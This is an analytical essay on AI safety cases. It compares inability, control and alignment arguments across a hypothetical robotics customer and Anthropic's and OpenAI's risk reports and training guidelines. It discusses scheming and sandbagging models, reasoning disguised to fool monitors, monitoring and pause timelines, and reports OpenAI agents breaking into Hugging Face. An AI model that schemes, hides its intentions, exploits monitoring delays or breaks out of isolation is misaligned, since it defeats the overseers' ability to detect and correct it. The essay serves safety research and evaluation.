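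If the three arguments were independent and equally strong, each could fail about one time in 34 and the case would still meet its target. With two arguments, each could fail only one time in 200. Either way, any single cause that would break all of them has to be rarer than 1 in 40,000, which is much harder to show.

The physical limits are the most valuable part of the combination. A stop that restricts how hard a robot arm can push works the same way however clever the code is, so hidden ability should matter much less. But such limits only prevent harm that requires exceeding them, and a laboratory robot could ruin valuable samples with gentle movements.

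Barrett and colleagues also warn that the several automated tools RobotCorp would use to check code could all miss the same faults, in which case they would catch no more together than one tool would alone. This is more likely if the agent helped write the tools, so only tools it had no part in writing would count towards the required variety.

Barrett and colleagues expect to remove the inability argument from future versions. Of the 18 defeaters (reasons the argument could fail) that they list for the combined case, 11 concern inability. DeepMind had assumed that it would oversee the model itself, but RobotCorp doesn't get that oversight when it buys the model. DeepMind also ruled out only severe harm, which its reviewers took to mean losses above $1 billion, a hundred times RobotCorp's limit. Barrett and colleagues find it somewhat incoherent to keep an argument that they describe elsewhere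 as flawed. They also think inability arguments will probably not be viable for the most capable models, and cite the stealth and situational awareness of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face.

Removing it should cost little. The argument was weak to begin with, and hidden ability would break it along with the code checks.

The case assumes that the agent is misaligned, so it doesn't depend on evidence of alignment. However, it is still a plan. Nobody has gathered the evidence for the code checks or the physical limits, and the draft allocates the whole 1 in 40,000 to harm through the product's code, leaving nothing for harm the agent does directly to RobotCorp's own systems. Barrett and colleagues therefore changed the decision the case was meant to support from whether to deploy the agent to whether RobotCorp's managers should fund more work.

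The exercise also shows how much work a developer's customers have to do. Barrett and colleagues want AI companies to supply safety arguments that customers can include in their own, as component makers do in other safety-critical industries. Either a real inability argument or an argument that the model is aligned wherever it is used would serve this purpose, but they know of no such alignment argument.

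### Where inability is no longer available

Under *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI can rely on a model's lack of dangerous abilities until the model reaches a threshold called High, when OpenAI needs a different argument. A model at High could make existing routes to severe harm worse, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model at the next threshold, Critical, could open up entirely new routes to severe harm, so OpenAI must also have safeguards while developing it.

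OpenAI's thresholds cover biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI systems that improve AI. In 2025 OpenAI was still developing tests for sandbagging, working independently over long periods and undermining safeguards, which are among the abilities a scheming model would need most. A model could therefore be below every threshold even if OpenAI had not shown that it was unable to scheme.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that GPT-6 Astra might have critical cyber abilities. Help Net Security reports that the company then extended its monitoring to everything Astra did with tools. In September, OpenAI formally designated Astra as Critical, the first of its models to reach that level. OpenAI was right not to wait for proof, because an inability argument fails once the developer can't show that the model lacks the ability, even if nobody has shown that the model has it.

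A developer that can no longer argue that a model is unable to cause one kind of harm may still be able to argue it for another. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached one of its chemical and biological thresholds but not the next. The company therefore needs safeguards against the less severe harm, but can still argue that the model is unable to cause the more severe one. That argument needs a wide margin of safety, and the margin has presumably shrunk.

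### What Anthropic's risk reports rest on

In its 2025 pilot risk report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic concluded that the risk of sabotage by the model was very low but not completely negligible. Anthropic was moderately confident that Opus 4 had no consistent dangerous goals, and also moderately confident that it lacked the skill to carry out complicated sabotage unnoticed. It didn't consider these points sufficient, so it went through the most likely routes to harm one at a time. METR reviewed the report and agreed with the conclusion, but not with every argument for it.

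Anthropic's risk report on Opus 4 relied heavily on evidence that the model was aligned, but it also relied substantially on the model's limited abilities. Even if Anthropic had assumed that Opus 4 was misaligned, it could have argued that the model was too unskilled to do much covert damage. It might have reached the same conclusion with a somewhat higher estimate of the risk.

This is harder to argue for later models. Claude Mythos Preview's jump in ability led Anthropic to give less weight to its track record, and it also weakens any claim that the model lacks the skill for covert sabotage. The jump therefore weakens both the alignment argument and the inability argument, much as the hidden ability did in the invented example.

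METR's March 2026 review of Claude Opus 4.6 also raised doubts about the evidence of alignment. If that evidence is weaker and the model is more capable, the safety argument has to rely more on safeguards. Without evidence of alignment, Anthropic probably couldn't support its conclusions about its newest models unless it could show that its safeguards would stop a skilled and patient opponent.

### What OpenAI's documents rest on

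OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) proposes that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star". It doubts that developers can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI ability brings new complexity.

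The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists alignment training, containment and monitoring as the main technical measures. None of these is a claim that the model lacks a dangerous ability. OpenAI describes alignment training as the first line of defence, and its advice is mostly about how to avoid accidentally rewarding bad behaviour, such as by cleaning training data and penalising models that exploit flaws in a task instead of completing it.

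The automated systems that grade a model's work should also not have access to its reasoning. If they did, training might reward reasoning that only looked innocent, and the model could learn to disguise its intentions. Monitoring would be less reliable too, so a mistake in training could weaken two of the three measures at once.

To counter commercial pressure, OpenAI also wants several senior managers to review each safety case, with any one of them able to veto the training run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The managers in charge of training would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. This is a sensible precaution, although the reviewers would all still work for OpenAI.

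The September guidelines cover only training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, explains how the company's reliance on each kind of protection changes later. During research, the company relies heavily on security and isolation. The Hugging Face incident persuaded it not to rely on isolation alone, and it now monitors its frontier models in most settings.

IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to do so. Deciding to give that order may take much longer. In August, OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing, and gave staff up to another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before pausing the work. The argument for safety in training therefore depends on isolation to prevent most kinds of fast, irreversible harm.

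OpenAI's employees can give models used inside the company access to the wider internet, internal messages, code and infrastructure. OpenAI says that alignment and system-level controls become more important as models get more access, both in internal use and after release. The weights in the table are a rough judgement of how much each argument contributes and do not come from the companies.

| Case | Inability | Limited means | Safeguards | Evidence of alignment | Would the conclusion survive without evidence of alignment? |
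| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RobotCorp's draft | Little, and due for removal | Some | Most | None | Yes, if the missing evidence turns out well |
| Anthropic on Claude Opus 4 | Much | Some | Some | Much | Perhaps, with a higher estimate of risk |
| Anthropic on Claude Mythos Preview | Less | Some | Some | Much | Probably not |
| OpenAI during training | Little | Much | Much | Some | Yes, if isolation and monitoring hold |
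| OpenAI in internal use | Little | Some | Much | Much | Probably not |
| OpenAI after release | Little | Little | Much | Much | Probably not |

Alignment matters more as a model's access grows. Suppose a scheming model would cause the unacceptable outcome 0.05 per cent of the time in a sealed training environment, and 2 per cent of the time once employees connect it to the company's systems. A developer with a limit of 0.1 per cent needs no evidence of alignment to train the model, but to use it internally, the developer has to show that the chance of scheming is at most 5 per cent.

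OpenAI has the reasonable reply that a model moves to the next stage only after a safety review, and by then the company knows more about it. But much of that knowledge comes from settings where the model had fewer opportunities to do harm, so it is least informative about opportunities that appear only at the next stage.

### How reliable the evidence of alignment is

Alexa Pan of Redwood Research criticised the reliability of developers' alignment assessments in July 2026. That month, OpenAI disclosed that a model built for long tasks had failed during limited internal use in ways its existing tests did not cover. The company paused access to the model, wrote new tests based on the failures and then restored limited access. Developers should respond this way to failures they can detect and recover from, but this approach offers less protection against a model that behaves well until it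 can do something irreversible.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in December, describes three sources of evidence: fixed tests for known kinds of misbehaviour, observations from training and real use, and AI agents that try to provoke a model into misbehaving. The company accepts that testing can't cover every situation a model might meet, and considers the three together stronger than any one alone. They have different weaknesses, but all three could miss a model that hides its goals well enough.

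OpenAI also compared test results with real use. Models that did better in the tests tended to do better in real use. Models that often reasoned about the test itself respected warnings more often in real use than in similar test cases, which is surprising because one might expect models to behave better when they know someone is testing them.

These findings are mildly reassuring because they suggest that tests can show which of two models behaves better. But a safety case needs an accurate estimate of how often a model misbehaves, and the tests got that rate wrong, even if the error was in a harmless direction this time. A scheming model might also respect every ordinary warning, since ignoring one would gain it little and could expose it.

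Outside reviewers could help to settle how much these measurements are worth. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists the four claims that Apollo will assess:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
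2. Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring out such behaviour.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. Anyone monitoring a model could detect the reasoning behind it.

The first three are about alignment, and only the last supports a control argument. But the second and third also depend on the last. If models can plan subversion without leaving detectable reasoning, nobody having caught one trying is much weaker evidence. Apollo's assessment of detectability may therefore matter more than the rest.

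Critics doubt that the reviewers will see enough. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale. She objects that the reviewers can't read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees. She says interviews matter because employees can point out what a reviewer has missed. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list.

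OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for this kind of review, that it expects to deepen the arrangement, and that reviewers can ask to speak to other employees. Apollo can also publish unfavourable findings, although OpenAI may remove confidential evidence. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. These terms are better than no outside review, but Von Arx's objection is serious because developers often haven't noticed the causes that break several arguments at once.

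### Objections to safety cases as a method

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, argue that AI researchers have borrowed the idea of a safety case without enough of the method behind it. In established industries, engineers begin a safety case when development starts and keep it up to date until they retire the system. An aircraft is safe because of careful decisions throughout its development, not merely because it didn't crash in testing. Feakins and colleagues complain that AI safety cases tend to treat a finished model as safe because its developer could find nothing wrong with it.

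They also object to Clymer and colleagues' advice to read a risk case alongside the safety case, partly because the UK's Ministry of Defence has rejected risk cases. They criticize the template by Goemans and colleagues for using test evidence to directly support the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyber attack, without an argument explaining why that evidence is enough.

OpenAI's September guidelines partly address the complaint about timing, since they apply before and during training. It is less clear what evidence from early development could show. Nobody can calculate how a change to the training data affects a model's goals in the way that aircraft engineers can calculate how a change to a wing affects the load it will bear. Some early choices do help to bound what a model can do. For example, Feakins and colleagues suggest changing a model's training to limit its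 knowledge of weapons. But many of the other decisions a developer could describe would be evidence about the model's goals, so a safety case that included them would probably rest more on alignment.

Feakins and colleagues report a different complaint from Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. The danger is that a team required to produce a convincing argument for safety has less reason to look for evidence against it. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. They think Greenblatt correctly describes what happens when safety cases become a paper exercise.

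Sceptics also question high-assurance cases, which would have to show that the risk of an existential catastrophe is very low. Suppose the limit is 0.25 per cent over a company's lifetime, and unusually favourable evidence has reduced the estimated chance that its model is scheming to 3 per cent. The remaining arguments would still have to show that the risk of catastrophe is no more than a twelfth of that. Sceptics think this would be difficult for a model that outperforms the best human experts, especially if the company had to build and check its safeguards in a hurry. They also doubt that a company would stop for years to get the missing evidence while its competitors carried on. If it is going to proceed anyway, they would prefer that it give an honest estimate of the risk.

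Events in 2026 count slightly against the claim that companies won't stop. OpenAI paused for 11 days after the incident of 20 September, and it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident. The companies made real sacrifices, but the delays lasted days or weeks, not the years that sceptics have in mind.

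OpenAI's leaders want companies to share such costs through common standards. According to InfoCom, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose that companies show they have adequate safeguards before their models cross each threshold of ability. For the first threshold, they would focus on whether people can still monitor the models. They also propose limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and these limits could rise as confidence in safety methods grows. They argue that even a fully aligned system might escape human control if people could no longer understand what it was doing.

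A limit on ability would help keep inability and control arguments usable, because developers would agree not to build models for which those arguments fail. Such a limit would require a reliable measure of ability. OpenAI favours combining perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, with other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Those improvements are part of what elicitation is supposed to uncover, so a model could meet a limit based on perplexity and still have dangerous abilities that nobody had found.
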